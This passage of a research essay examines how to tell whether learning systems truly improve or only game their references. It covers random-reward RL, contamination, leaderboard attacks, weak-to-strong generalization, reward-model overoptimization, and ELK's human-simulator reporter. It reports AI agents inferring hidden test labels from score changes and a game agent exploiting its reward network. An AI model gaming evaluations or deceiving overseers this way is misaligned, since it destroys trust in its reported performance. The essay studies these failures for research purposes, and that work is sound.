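| A wrong majority answer | 24.1 |
| Any answer, with a 50% chance | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards thus produced nearly three quarters as much gain as correct ones. Subtracting the gain from random rewards leaves 7.7 points for correct rewards and 5.7 for majority votes. This is only a rough guide, since different rewards may improve the model in different ways. Shafayat and colleagues found that majority-vote training roughly doubled this same model's accuracy, but random rewards might have produced part of that gain.

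The effect depended on the model family and the test. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved when wrong answers earned the reward, while Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed the same or got worse with such rewards. On AIME 2025, a competition newer than all the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

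Shao and colleagues' main explanation is that training made an existing behavior more frequent. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65 percent of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. These answers were right 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for the others. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to 95.6 percent. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this shift would have raised overall accuracy to about 59 percent, which would account for roughly half of the gain.

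A test without any training supports this explanation. Making Qwen begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points, while the same sentence lowered accuracy by 21.6 points for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. But code can't be the whole explanation, because rewarding wrong answers still improved Qwen's MATH-500 score when answers containing Python earned nothing.

Random rewards should push each word's probability up as often as down, so it is unclear how they could favour any habit. Shao and colleagues point to *clipping*, GRPO's limit on how much one round of training can change a probability. If the limit is a rise of 20 percent, a word with a probability of 0.5 reaches it at 0.6. A word with a probability of 0.85 never reaches it, because the limit would be 1.02 and a probability cannot exceed 1. Clipping could therefore favour what the model already tends to write. When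 Shao and colleagues removed it, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain, though some runs improved by chance.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues instead attribute the gains to data contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the model's training data. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed the rest word for word in 54.6 percent of cases, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer set of problems, Qwen's rate was zero. When they trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the gains to memorized answers.

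Wu and colleagues also found that the standard chat format lowered the starting score by making the untrained model much less accurate. Much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model back to the accuracy it had without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a related objection to several similar studies. They argue that if training improves reasoning, the trained model should at least outperform the untrained model with ordinary prompting.

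Later experiments cast doubt on both clipping and contamination as complete explanations. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that clipping affected at most 0.2 percent of tokens in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it, contrary to Shao and colleagues' result. Random rewards also helped a Llama model that had learned from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. In a run without clipping, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6 to 76.6 percent within 100 steps, before training became unstable and accuracy dropped. Memorization remains possible, because the paper reports signs of contamination in both the original Llama model and DeepSeek-R1.

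Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. If *c* of 16 sampled answers are right, correct rewards give the right answers a combined push of *c*(16 − *c*)/16, before scaling. This push is 4 when eight answers are right and 1.75 when fourteen are. On average, random rewards remove all of it, so the loss is smaller in the second case, but the average push left is zero in both. The formula may help explain why stronger models train more smoothly, but it doesn't explain why their accuracy rises.

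In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested saved versions of the open model OLMo 2, taken from different stages of its original training, on newly generated arithmetic problems. Near the end of the general stage, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 4.3 points, while correct rewards raised it by 79.5. Just after a more specialized stage began, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points, though four of the eight runs produced most of this gain. The effect was unstable, with the average change ranging from −11.8 to +26.8 points across twelve versions from the specialized stage.

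In another experiment, Mao and colleagues trained two versions of the model on identical answers with identical random rewards. With one set of answers, the later version gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one 0.6. Because the answers and rewards were the same, the difference must come from the models. The later version's best run rose from 13.5 to 80 percent, but identifying that run requires the answer key. The average is therefore the better measure of what random rewards achieve without an answer key.

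Mao and colleagues conclude that random rewards can bring out abilities that a model has but doesn't yet use reliably. They acknowledge that the model may only have learned a better way of producing answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes the cause as unresolved because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

Whatever causes the rise in scores, the control is to train a second copy of the model with random rewards. The experimenter should repeat both kinds of training several times, use more than one model family, and test on new problems.

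Feedback at answer time can also raise scores even when its content is misleading. *TR-ICRL* (2026) describes a method that gives Qwen2.5-7B messages about its attempts, based on the majority answer. Misleading messages worked less well than these, but better than no messages. One suggested reason is that the model is usually wrong on hard questions, so it helps when a message happens to reject its answer and prompts it to re-examine the question. Comparing feedback only with no feedback would therefore overstate the value of the feedback's content.

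### When help makes less difference

A system can benefit less from outside help over time without having learned anything from it. Lu gives an example in which an outside fix always repairs half of a system's errors and never makes a right answer wrong. The system's unaided accuracy rises from 0.4 to 0.8 for an unrelated reason, so its accuracy with the fix rises from 0.7 to 0.9. The benefit of the fix falls from 0.3 to 0.1 because the system has fewer errors left to repair.

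Dividing the benefit by the unaided error rate shows this, because the result is one half both before (0.3/0.6) and after (0.1/0.2). Lu cautions that this adjustment can also mislead if the remaining errors are of a different kind, if the fix sometimes does harm, or if the system uses the fix differently.

A system's unaided score can rise even if it doesn't learn to correct the errors that the fix repairs. Suppose a system solves 40 of 100 problems and the fix repairs 30 of the other 60. If the system learns to solve exactly those 30, the fix no longer helps. If it learns to solve the other 30 instead, the fix still repairs 30 problems, which are now all of the remaining errors. Unaided accuracy is 70 percent in both cases. The experimenter can distinguish the two cases by recording which problems the fix repaired at the start and testing those separately. The experimenter can also give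 a second system the same training without the fix, to find out how many of those problems the first would have learned to solve anyway.

### Scoring on the same test many times

Overall scores alone can reveal a test's answers. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Someone who changes one answer and resubmits the sheet sees the score rise or fall by 0.1 percentage points, which reveals the right answer to that question. After at most 1,001 submissions, they know every answer.

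A cruder method needs fewer submissions. Someone submits 400 sheets of random answers, reverses every answer on the sheets that score below 50 percent, and takes a majority vote on each question. After the reversals, the sheets average only about 1.3 points better than chance, but the vote scores about 69 percent on these questions and would score 50 percent on new ones.

Experimenters can get a milder version of this effect by accident when they try several designs and keep the highest-scoring one. Suppose they test 20 revision prompts on 200 questions, and each prompt has a true accuracy of 70 percent. If the chance errors are independent, the highest-scoring prompt will score about 76 percent on average. The same can happen inside a system that revises itself. Lu's program kept any edit that improved its score on a small sample of inputs. Before the common inputs changed, it did no better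 than the fixed program by the exact measure, despite the edits it had accepted.

In 2015 Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a remedy called the Ladder for public leaderboards in machine-learning competitions. It reports a new, rounded score only if a submission beats the previous best by more than a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a margin of one percentage point on the 1,000-question test, changing one answer at a time reveals almost nothing, and the reported score can rise at most 100 times, however many answer sheets people submit.

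Blum and Hardt proved a limit on how far the Ladder's reported best score can be from the best true accuracy so far. For *k* submissions and *n* test items, the error is at most of the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), even if each submission depends on all the earlier results. Many more submissions therefore add little to the possible error. With ordinary reporting, the random-sheet method can produce an error that grows roughly like √(*k*/*n*) while *k* is small compared with *n*.

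The Ladder protects only the best score. It hides every decline and any improvement smaller than the margin, so it can't measure how many right answers a revision spoils. An experimenter could use it while developing a system, but would still need unused questions at the end to measure the correction and spoiling rates.

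## Did the system learn the truth or only the reference?

A system can agree with its reference because it has learned what the reference measures, such as who wins a chess ending, or because it has learned to copy the reference. Both give the same answer wherever the reference is right.

For example, an engine might evaluate 950 of 1,000 endgame positions correctly. A network that gives the true result for every position agrees with the engine on 950 of them, while a network that copies the engine agrees on all 1,000, so scoring by agreement would rank the copy higher. The two networks differ only on the 50 positions that the engine gets wrong, and the experimenter usually doesn't know which ones those are. The experimenter can instead create cases in which the truth and the reference differ.

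### Separating the truth from the reference

The table lists six interventions for a chess network that has learned from an engine's evaluations. A *held-out reference* is a second, independent reference that never influenced the system and is used only for scoring.

| Intervention | If the network tracks the truth | If it copies the engine | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|---|
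| Change the world but not the reference, for example by making stalemate a win | Estimates move to the new values | Estimates stay at the old values | The network had no way to learn of the change |
| Change the reference but not the world, for example by training further with another engine | Estimates stay where they were right | Estimates follow the new engine | The new engine uses another scale or deserves more trust |
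| Plant errors in the reference | Estimates stay right on the altered positions | Estimates repeat the errors | Random errors averaged out, or deferring was reasonable |
| Score on new kinds of positions | Accuracy holds up | Accuracy falls | The new positions are harder |
| Score with a held-out reference | Agreement with both references rises | Agreement with the held-out reference stalls or falls | The references share mistakes |
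| Remove the reference | Accuracy holds up | Accuracy falls if the network was still consulting the engine | The network has stored a copy |

Removing the reference is the weakest of these tests, because a network that has memorized the engine's evaluations will pass it. It is also difficult to decide when to remove the reference. Lu also tested when a learner can stop querying its teacher. Under one rule, the learner stopped once its predictions on a fixed set of inputs had stayed the same for two checks in a row. When nine tenths of the inputs came from a narrow, common group and the rest from the full range, the learner stopped too early in 193 of 600 trials, because its predictions had stabilized while it was still wrong on more than 2 percent of inputs.

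Pleiss and colleagues tested language models on three groups of 500 chess positions: positions that occur at least 1,000 times in a database of master games, positions reached by random legal moves and absent from the database, and positions with the pieces on random squares. The models' moves got worse as the positions became less familiar. On the boards with randomly placed pieces, models without extended reasoning played no better than a program that picks legal moves at random.

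This decline could be partly because the random boards are harder. The researchers consider illegal moves their best evidence, because the rules are the same in every position, yet the models broke them far more often in unfamiliar ones. But even this measure is imperfect, since a king is probably in check more often when the pieces stand on random squares, and check makes most moves illegal. The result is also about familiarity in general. A network that had learned to imitate an engine very well might do so in new positions too, so the experimenter still needs correct values for those positions.

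### Planting errors

To plant errors, the experimenter changes some of the reference's values, keeps the originals, and trains the system on the altered set. The experimenter then knows exactly where the reference is wrong, but the results are still hard to interpret for three reasons.

A network can appear to have corrected random errors in its training labels when it has only averaged them. Suppose all positions of a certain type are wins, with a value of +1, and the experimenter changes a random tenth of the labels to −1. The average label is then 0.8. A network that minimizes squared error and can't tell the altered positions from the others will settle on about 0.8 for all of them. If the experimenter counts any estimate above 0.5 as a win, the network will be scored as correct on every altered position.

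Systematic errors have the opposite problem. If the experimenter labels every rook ending with a king on the edge of the board as a draw, a network trained only on those labels has no evidence that they are wrong. Its mistakes therefore don't show that it would follow the labels over contrary evidence. The test is informative only for a system with some independent access to the truth, such as a search that reaches checkmates or earlier training on other data.

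Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) demonstrated both effects in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Their main experiments trained strong models on the answers of weaker ones, but they also ran a smaller experiment with simple classifiers. The teacher used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce the teacher's mistakes exactly, and it ended up hardly more accurate than the teacher. They then flipped correct labels at random until the error rate matched the teacher's. Trained on these labels, the student became much more accurate than the labels themselves. When they added random errors to a teacher's own labels, the student filtered out those errors but kept the teacher's mistakes, reaching roughly that teacher's accuracy.

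They also planted errors in training data for full language models. Each version of the data had the same error rate but a different pattern, such as wrong labels on random questions or on the longest ones. The models' accuracy varied widely between patterns, and they learned the errors on long questions especially fast. So the share of planted errors a system resists depends on which errors are planted as well as on the system.

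The third difficulty is that deferring to the reference can be reasonable. Suppose a system is 70 percent sure of its answer to a yes-or-no question, and a reference that is right 95 percent of the time disagrees. If their errors are independent, the probability that the reference is right is

(0.95 × 0.30) / (0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70) ≈ 89%

The system should change its answer, even if this question has a planted error. If it had been 99 percent sure, the probability that the reference was right would be only 16 percent, and it should keep its answer. A fair test therefore plants errors on questions where the system was right beforehand and had good reason to be more confident in its own answer than in the reference.

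Two additions make the result easier to interpret. Testing the system on new positions that fit the planted pattern shows whether it memorized individual errors or learned the pattern. Training a second copy on the original labels shows how many of the mistakes the system would have made anyway.

### Students that outdo a flawed teacher

In their main experiments, Burns and colleagues used a teacher's natural mistakes instead of planted ones. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers to find out how well it could do. The main measure is

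share of gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (student trained on correct answers − teacher)

In one image-recognition test, the teacher was right 56.6 percent of the time, and a student that copied it perfectly would have scored the same. A student that used the features of a stronger vision model scored 64.2 percent when trained on the teacher's labels and 74.9 percent when trained on correct ones. With the teacher's labels, it therefore recovered 42 percent of the gap between the teacher's score and the score it reached with correct labels.

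Almost all the students did better than their teachers. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap, though only about a quarter with the weakest teacher. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest teachers but could recover more than 40 percent when the teacher was not much weaker than the student. When predicting which of two ChatGPT responses people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10 percent of the gap.

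Unlike a network trained from scratch, the strong models had already learned a great deal about these tasks from their original training data, so the weak labels mainly had to indicate which knowledge to use. Their success shows that a flawed reference can help a model use knowledge that the reference doesn't contain, but not that the models learned the truth from the flawed labels alone.

The students also copied some mistakes. Comparing a student's accuracy with its rate of agreement with the teacher shows how many. On a yes-or-no task, let *w* be the teacher's accuracy and *q* the student's accuracy on the items that the teacher gets wrong. Where the teacher is right, being right and agreeing are the same thing. Where the teacher is wrong, a student is right only if it disagrees. Therefore

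student's accuracy − agreement = (1 − *w*) × (2*q* − 1)

A student can be more accurate than its teacher and still copy many of its mistakes. For example, if the teacher is right on 70 percent of items, and the student is right on 95 percent of those and 40 percent of the rest, the student's accuracy is 78.5 percent. But it agrees with the teacher on 84.5 percent of items and repeats 60 percent of the teacher's mistakes.

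Burns and colleagues found that agreement was often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy. A student that made no mistakes would agree with its teacher exactly as often as the teacher was right, so the excess indicates copying. They reduced the copying by adding a training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when those contradict the teacher's labels. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. In a few cases agreement fell below the student's accuracy, which by the formula means the student was right on more than half of the items the teacher got wrong.

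Copying also increased with training. When the student was much stronger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap on the language tasks, but finding the peak requires correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) likewise concludes from a theoretical analysis that too much training makes a strong model overfit weak supervision.

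Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them. One possible reason is that a weaker model's mistakes are hard for a stronger one to predict. Burns and colleagues made them easy to predict by adding the teacher's label to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" or the same with "incorrect". The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20 percent to 0.2 percent with ordinary training, and from about 80 to 5 percent with the confidence term. The students had therefore done well partly because answering the question was easier than predicting the teacher. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may be very good at predicting human mistakes.

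Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out part of this mathematically for students that learn in a linear way. In the simplest case, the student's mean squared error is the sum of two parts:

student's error = error it would make with correct labels + the part of the teacher's error that it can represent

The teacher's accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine how good a teacher it is. In one of their examples, the teachers' average squared error is 5 in both versions, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether the student can represent the teachers' largest errors.

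Using several teachers doesn't remove the need for correct answers. Comparing the teachers shows how their errors differ, but not what error they share. The same problem arises when a system shares its oracle's mistakes. Li and Cai construct two situations where the teachers' outputs are the same in both, but the best way to combine them differs. Unlabelled data can't distinguish the two situations, however much there is, but a small number of correct labels can.

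*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes other theories that explain a student's advantage by its larger capacity, stronger restrictions on what it learns, or training that ends before it absorbs all of the teacher's errors. None of these requires the student to recognize that its teacher is wrong.

Later methods have closed much more of the gap. *Trust Functions* (2026) learns which of the weak teacher's labels to trust and reports results nearly as good as training on correct labels. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, nine AI agents searched for better training methods for a student with 4 billion parameters and a teacher with half a billion. On a chat preference dataset, the agents recovered 97 percent of the gap after five days, compared with 23 percent for two of the human researchers after a week of tuning earlier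 methods.

That figure may be too high, because the agents could submit unlimited predictions to the server that held the correct answers, and some worked out test labels from the changes in their scores. Tests on other data are therefore more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, reports that the best method recovered 94 percent of the gap on mathematics and 47 percent on programming. The second-best recovered 75 percent on mathematics but made the student worse at programming. When the researchers applied one of the leading methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

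### When the proxy score keeps rising

Developers often train a language model to score highly with a reward model, a proxy for human judgment that has learned to predict which responses people prefer. If the language model learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes, its score rises while its responses get worse. Researchers call this *overoptimization*.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this with a held-out reference in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy models on 90,000 of this "gold" model's choices between pairs of responses. They then optimized a language model's responses for the proxy and scored them with both models. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score continued to rise.

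In the simplest method, *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes *n* responses to a prompt and the proxy picks the one it rates highest. The gold model's score followed the formula

gain in gold score = *d* × (α − β*d*)

where *d* measures how far the selection has moved the responses from what the model would normally write. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant α describes how useful the proxy is at first, and β how quickly its errors take over. The gain is largest at *d* = α/(2β) and back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of *n* up to 1,000 and then tested its predictions up to 60,000.

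Simple random error in the proxy can't explain the decline in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold score. Then a response that the proxy rates 2 points above average is, on average, 1 point better by the gold score, so choosing higher proxy scores still improves the responses on average. The decline therefore suggests that the proxy's errors have a pattern that optimization can find, or at least that they aren't normally distributed.

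More comparisons for the proxy to learn from delayed the decline, but with diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons *M* from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold score that a proxy could achieve grew roughly with √(log *M*). They also prove an upper limit of this kind for a simplified model:

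gain in gold score ≤ σ × √(2 log(1 + 2*pM*))

Here σ is the spread of the gold scores, and *p* is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If *p* is 1, this limit rises by only 37 percent when the number of comparisons grows 500-fold, the full range of the experiment. For the smallest proxy, growth with log *M* fitted the measurements almost equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

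Correcting the proxy during training helps only briefly. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), researchers trained a proxy to predict an expert model's scores and updated it as the language model changed. Each update made the proxy agree with the expert again, but the language model then overoptimized the new version within 200 training steps. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written feedback was more robust.

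These experiments show that the proxy and the held-out reference diverge, which scoring with the proxy alone would miss. They don't directly show that people would like the responses less, because the gold model has errors too. In the study by Gao and colleagues, the gold model and the proxies also used the same type of network, so they may have shared errors that neither score revealed.

### False feedback

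An experimenter can also change the reference while the system is answering by telling it that a right answer is wrong. A system that knows the answer should keep it, while one that defers to feedback will give it up. But a system that ignores all feedback would keep its right answers too, so the experimenter also needs to test the system with valid corrections.

Abbasloo and Cheng's experiment, in which other models supplied opposing answers, allows this comparison. We can gauge how well Qwen3-8B could tell good objections from bad ones by subtracting the share of right answers it gave up from the share of valid corrections it accepted.

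Training raised this difference only from 37 to 42 points, so it mostly made the system more reluctant to switch, whether or not the objection was valid. A test with only false feedback would have shown a 36-point improvement and missed the 31-point loss on valid corrections. At these rates, the training helps overall only if more than 46 percent of the objections are false.

A model may resist false feedback more easily when it can check the feedback. In Chen, Su and colleagues' experiment, another Qwen model could check the false statements it received from outside sources, and it almost never adopted them.

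### An agent that rewards the score bar

A small computer game called *Humans* shows how a system can correct its behaviour without correcting the idea behind it. Figures enter from the left, and the player saves them by drilling through obstacles so they can leave on the right. Each rescue lengthens a yellow score bar. The player can also make a figure explode, which kills it and any others nearby. A large yellow frowning face then appears across the score bar to signal the mistake.

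The game's designer trained a network to recognize rescues, using frames from just before and after each rescue in human play. The network was almost perfectly accurate on recordings it hadn't seen. But a rescue and a longer score bar always occurred together in those recordings, and edited frames showed that the network responded mainly to the bar. When the agent learned to maximize the network's output, it blew up one figure after another, because the yellow face looked like a large increase in the score.

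The agent then looked for the error in three steps:

1. It compared the frames that earned high rewards in its own play with those from human play. A classifier separated the two sets immediately, although it took longer to tell early levels from later ones. The agent was therefore earning its reward in an unfamiliar way.
2. It trained a second reward network on the original data, adding its own high-reward frames as examples that deserve no reward. The best strategy for this network was to drill constantly, which is almost as good as perfect play. The frames that earned high rewards now looked much like those from human play.
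3. Since it didn't know which reward network was right, it chose its actions by the lower of the two rewards. This saved nearly all the figures.

The agent detected a wrong reward and replaced it without new information from people. However, the second step assumes that an unfamiliar way of earning rewards is a mistake, so an agent that had discovered a better way to save the figures would have discarded that too.

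Another programmer repeated the experiment and tested the reward networks with two kinds of edited frames. In the first, the bar that serves as the signal grew without a rescue. In the second, a figure was rescued but the bar stayed the same. A network that had learned what a rescue is would respond only to the second kind.

| Reward network | Bar grows, no rescue | Rescue, bar frozen |
|---|---|---|
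| Original | 0.578 | near 0 |
| Corrected with the agent's own mistakes | 0.597 | near 0 |

The correction stopped the explosions, but the network still rewarded the bar instead of the rescue. The programmer found the same pattern with any number of added mistakes up to 720. The programmer suggested that this was because the added frames came from actual play, where a rescue never happens without a longer bar, so they could teach the network that explosions don't count but not how to tell the bar from the rescue.

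It worked better to add as few as 40 edited frames that showed a rescue with a frozen bar and were labelled as deserving a reward. The network began to respond to such rescues on levels it hadn't trained on. Its response to the bar alone fell from 0.516 to 0.191, even though no frames showing only that were labelled as wrong. This is one informal experiment on a toy game, but it makes the distinction unusually clear. Anyone who judged the correction by the agent's play would have concluded that the network had learned what a rescue is.

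### The reporter problem

In *Humans*, the designer could produce edited frames because they knew what a rescue was. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, considers what happens when people can't tell whether the reference is wrong.

Its main example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the *predictor*, forecasts what the security cameras will show. To do this well, it may need an internal representation of what is actually happening in the vault. Another part, the *reporter*, uses that representation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter on cases where they are confident of the answer.

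At least two reporters would do equally well in this training. A *direct translator* answers according to what the predictor represents about the vault. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the cameras would believe and gives that answer. They differ only in cases such as a thief taking the diamond and putting a picture of it in front of the camera. The direct translator then answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there, which people would have labelled as correct.

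More training examples of the same kind don't help, because the human simulator matches every label by definition. If the labels come from better-informed people with more cameras, training may just produce a reporter that simulates those people. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers favouring simpler or faster reporters, but describes cases where this would favour the human simulator. The experiment in which Burns and colleagues added the teacher's label to each question is a rough practical counterpart to these cases, because it made the teacher's judgment very easy to reproduce.

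Lu proves that if two situations look identical to a decision-maker but require different answers, no decision rule can be right in both, and processing the same observations further doesn't help. In the vault, this limit applies to the people but not necessarily to the AI system, because the predictor may represent the theft even though the camera images look normal. People can't tell the two reporters apart by comparing their answers with labels based on those images. They need further evidence, such as a sensor that the thief couldn't fool, or some way to examine how the reporter arrives at its answers.

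### What a finite number of answers can prove

A long record of correct answers doesn't prove that a system has learned the underlying rule, because a table listing those answers would produce the same record. Lu proves a formal version of this for an oracle that answers yes-or-no questions about whole numbers. Any finite set of its answers is consistent both with a lookup table, which a computer can easily follow, and with a set of answers so complex that no program could produce all of them. Observing the answers therefore can't establish which kind of source they came from. The theorem is about the oracle's computing power, but the lookup table argument applies to learned systems too.

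An example from Lu shows how different rules can fit the same answers. A learner asks a teacher about the numbers 3, 5 and 6 (011, 101 and 110 in binary) and receives the answers no, yes and yes. The rule "yes if exactly one of the last two digits is 1" fits these answers, and so does "yes if the third digit from the right is 1". The two rules disagree about the number 1 (001), so a learner with the wrong rule would have passed every test so far.

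A finite number of questions can be enough if the experimenter knows something about the possible rules. In Lu's example, the answer always depends on whether a certain selection of the last three digits contains an odd number of 1s, so three well-chosen questions determine the answer for every number. The question about 6 added no information, because its answer follows from the answers for 3 and 5. Asking about 1 instead would have determined the rule. This guarantee requires knowing in advance that the rule has this form, and no experimenter knows that about a neural network that evaluates chess positions.

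Random sampling provides a weaker guarantee without that knowledge. A system that is wrong on at least 2 percent of positions has less than a 5 percent chance of getting 149 random positions all right. A system that had only memorized its training positions would be very unlikely to pass if nearly all the sampled positions were new. But a perfect copy of an engine that is wrong about one position in 1,000 would pass 86 percent of the time. The test can show that the system is accurate on the kind of positions sampled. To find out whether it is copying the engine, the experimenter needs enough positions that the engine gets wrong.

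## When should a system's verdict on itself overrule its first judgment?

A system's verdict on its own output should overrule that output if following the verdict does more good than harm in cases where the two disagree. Verdicts that are accurate on average can fail this test, because they may be least accurate in those cases.

### Ranking moves and vetoing them

Nous, Pebblebed's experimental chess engine, plays without a tree search (Daggupati, 2026). Its network has 55 million parameters and two outputs, a policy that proposes moves and a critic that rates positions from −1 to +1. The critic's estimates correlated at 0.86 with those of Stockfish at depth 16 and differed from them by 0.13 on average.

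Daggupati used the critic to choose moves in two ways. One was ranking, where the critic's scores for the resulting positions decided which move the engine played. The other was a veto, where the engine played the policy's first choice unless the critic scored another candidate higher by more than a set margin. Every ranking method Daggupati tried with this critic made the engine weaker. The veto added an estimated 100 to 150 Elo points, equivalent to scoring 64 to 70 percent against the engine without it.

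Daggupati then retrained only the critic, using 8 million engine evaluations of moves, which cut its average error to 0.061. One of the ranking methods, which judges each move by the opponent's most damaging reply, now made the engine stronger. Pebblebed gives an example from move 27 of a real game, where the old critic chose a knight move that gave up a win and the new one chose the winning queen capture.

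A critic's correlation of 0.86 across all positions can be too low for ranking moves. Much of it may come from telling won positions from lost ones, but ranking requires comparing moves in the same position, whose values may differ by less than the critic's typical error. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026) notes that in deep reinforcement learning the best two actions in a state often have very similar values, so small changes in the estimates can change which action looks best.

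Halving the critic's error can reverse the result, as an invented example shows. Suppose a position has one good move and 20 blunders, each 0.5 worse than the good move, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed.

- **Ranking with an average error of 0.13.** The critic gives its highest score to a blunder in about 14 percent of such positions. Ranking therefore harms any policy that blunders less often than that.
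- **A veto with the same critic and a margin of 0.4.** If the policy has chosen the good move, the critic replaces it with a blunder less than once in 1,000 positions. If the policy has chosen a blunder, the critic rates the good move at least 0.4 higher about two thirds of the time.
- **Ranking with an average error of 0.061.** The critic prefers a blunder less than once in 10,000 positions.

A real critic's errors are neither independent nor normally distributed, so the point at which ranking starts to help has to come from measurement.

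### How strong the evidence from Nous is

Daggupati reports that the ranking method based on the opponent's reply lowered the score by 20 points over 75 games with the old critic and raised it by 10.7 points over 150 games with the new one. These must be percentage points, because chess scores change in steps of half a point. They correspond to 15 games in 75 and 16 in 150.

If each figure compares two runs of that length and win rates are near 50 percent, the 95 percent margin of error is about 16 points for 75 games and 11 points for 150. The 20-point loss is then larger than chance would usually produce, but the 10.7-point gain is just within the 150-game margin. If win rates are near 80 percent, that margin shrinks to 9 points and the gain just exceeds it. The evidence that ranking now helps is therefore borderline.

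The evidence that the new critic ranks better than the old one is stronger. The two results differ by 30.7 points, about three times the typical chance error of 10. But this method did worst of those Daggupati tried with the old critic, so regression to the mean may explain part of the difference.

Nous's win rate against Stockfish's second-weakest setting also rose from 61 to 88 percent over 150 games when the new critic came into use. That rise is too large to be due to chance, but the policy had also trained on about twice as much data by the later of the two versions Daggupati lists.

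All of this comes from one small model rated about 1600, in a report by the firm that built it, Pebblebed, which Adams (2025) describes in *Hello, World!* as a venture capital firm and an AI research lab. The critic improved by fitting an engine's evaluations rather than by correcting itself, and Daggupati measured the improvement against Stockfish too, so part of the fall in error could be imitation. The game results are better evidence on this point because the rules of chess decide who wins.

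Daggupati also used reinforcement learning to train the policy on chess tactics, with rewards from three sources. The table shows how much each source raised the share of new puzzles in which Nous found the right first move.

| Source of the reward | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Share of the known solution that the model reproduced | 7.0 |
| A weak critic, with an average error of 0.13 | 4.8 |
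| Nous's own critic, with an average error of 0.061 | 2.2 |

Daggupati concludes that the reward has to carry truth from outside the system. Surprisingly, the more accurate critic produced the smaller gain, perhaps because a system's own critic shares its blind spots. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found such a pattern in models that check answers to questions about medical images. Every model was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer itself, even though it wasn't shown who wrote it.

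But the comparison doesn't cleanly separate internal from external rewards, because Nous's own critic had learned from an engine. The difference between the two critics may also be chance. At an accuracy of about 70 percent, reliably distinguishing a gain of 4.8 points from one of 2.2 would take about 2,500 puzzles per version, or fewer if both versions were tested on the same ones. Daggupati doesn't report the number of puzzles or any repeated training runs, and Pebblebed's essay calls this result "closer to the noise" than the others.

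### When a weak ranking still helps

A critic that ranks poorly can still improve decisions. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a language-model agent that does household tasks in a text game. At each step the agent proposed four actions, and the experimenters tried each one in a copy of the game so that the agent's critic could value the result. The success rate was 70.4 percent when the critic chose the action and 56.9 percent when a majority vote among the four proposals decided it.

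The critic ranked only 57 percent of 195 pairs of actions correctly, where guessing would give 50 percent. Most of its mistakes probably did little harm, because the two values it compared typically differed by only 0.008. When one action had succeeded in all three trial continuations and the other in none, the critic ranked 11 of 12 pairs correctly.

The agent's first judgment was also easy to improve on. The majority vote did only 2.5 points better than a single random proposal, so the critic overruled a choice that contained little information. Nous's policy probably contained much more information about which moves were good, and ranking discarded it.

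Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures*, studied a case where the first judgment is usually right. Language models wrote many plans for combining disaster-response tools, and a majority vote picked one. A second model, which had the tools' specifications, then chose among the three most popular plans.

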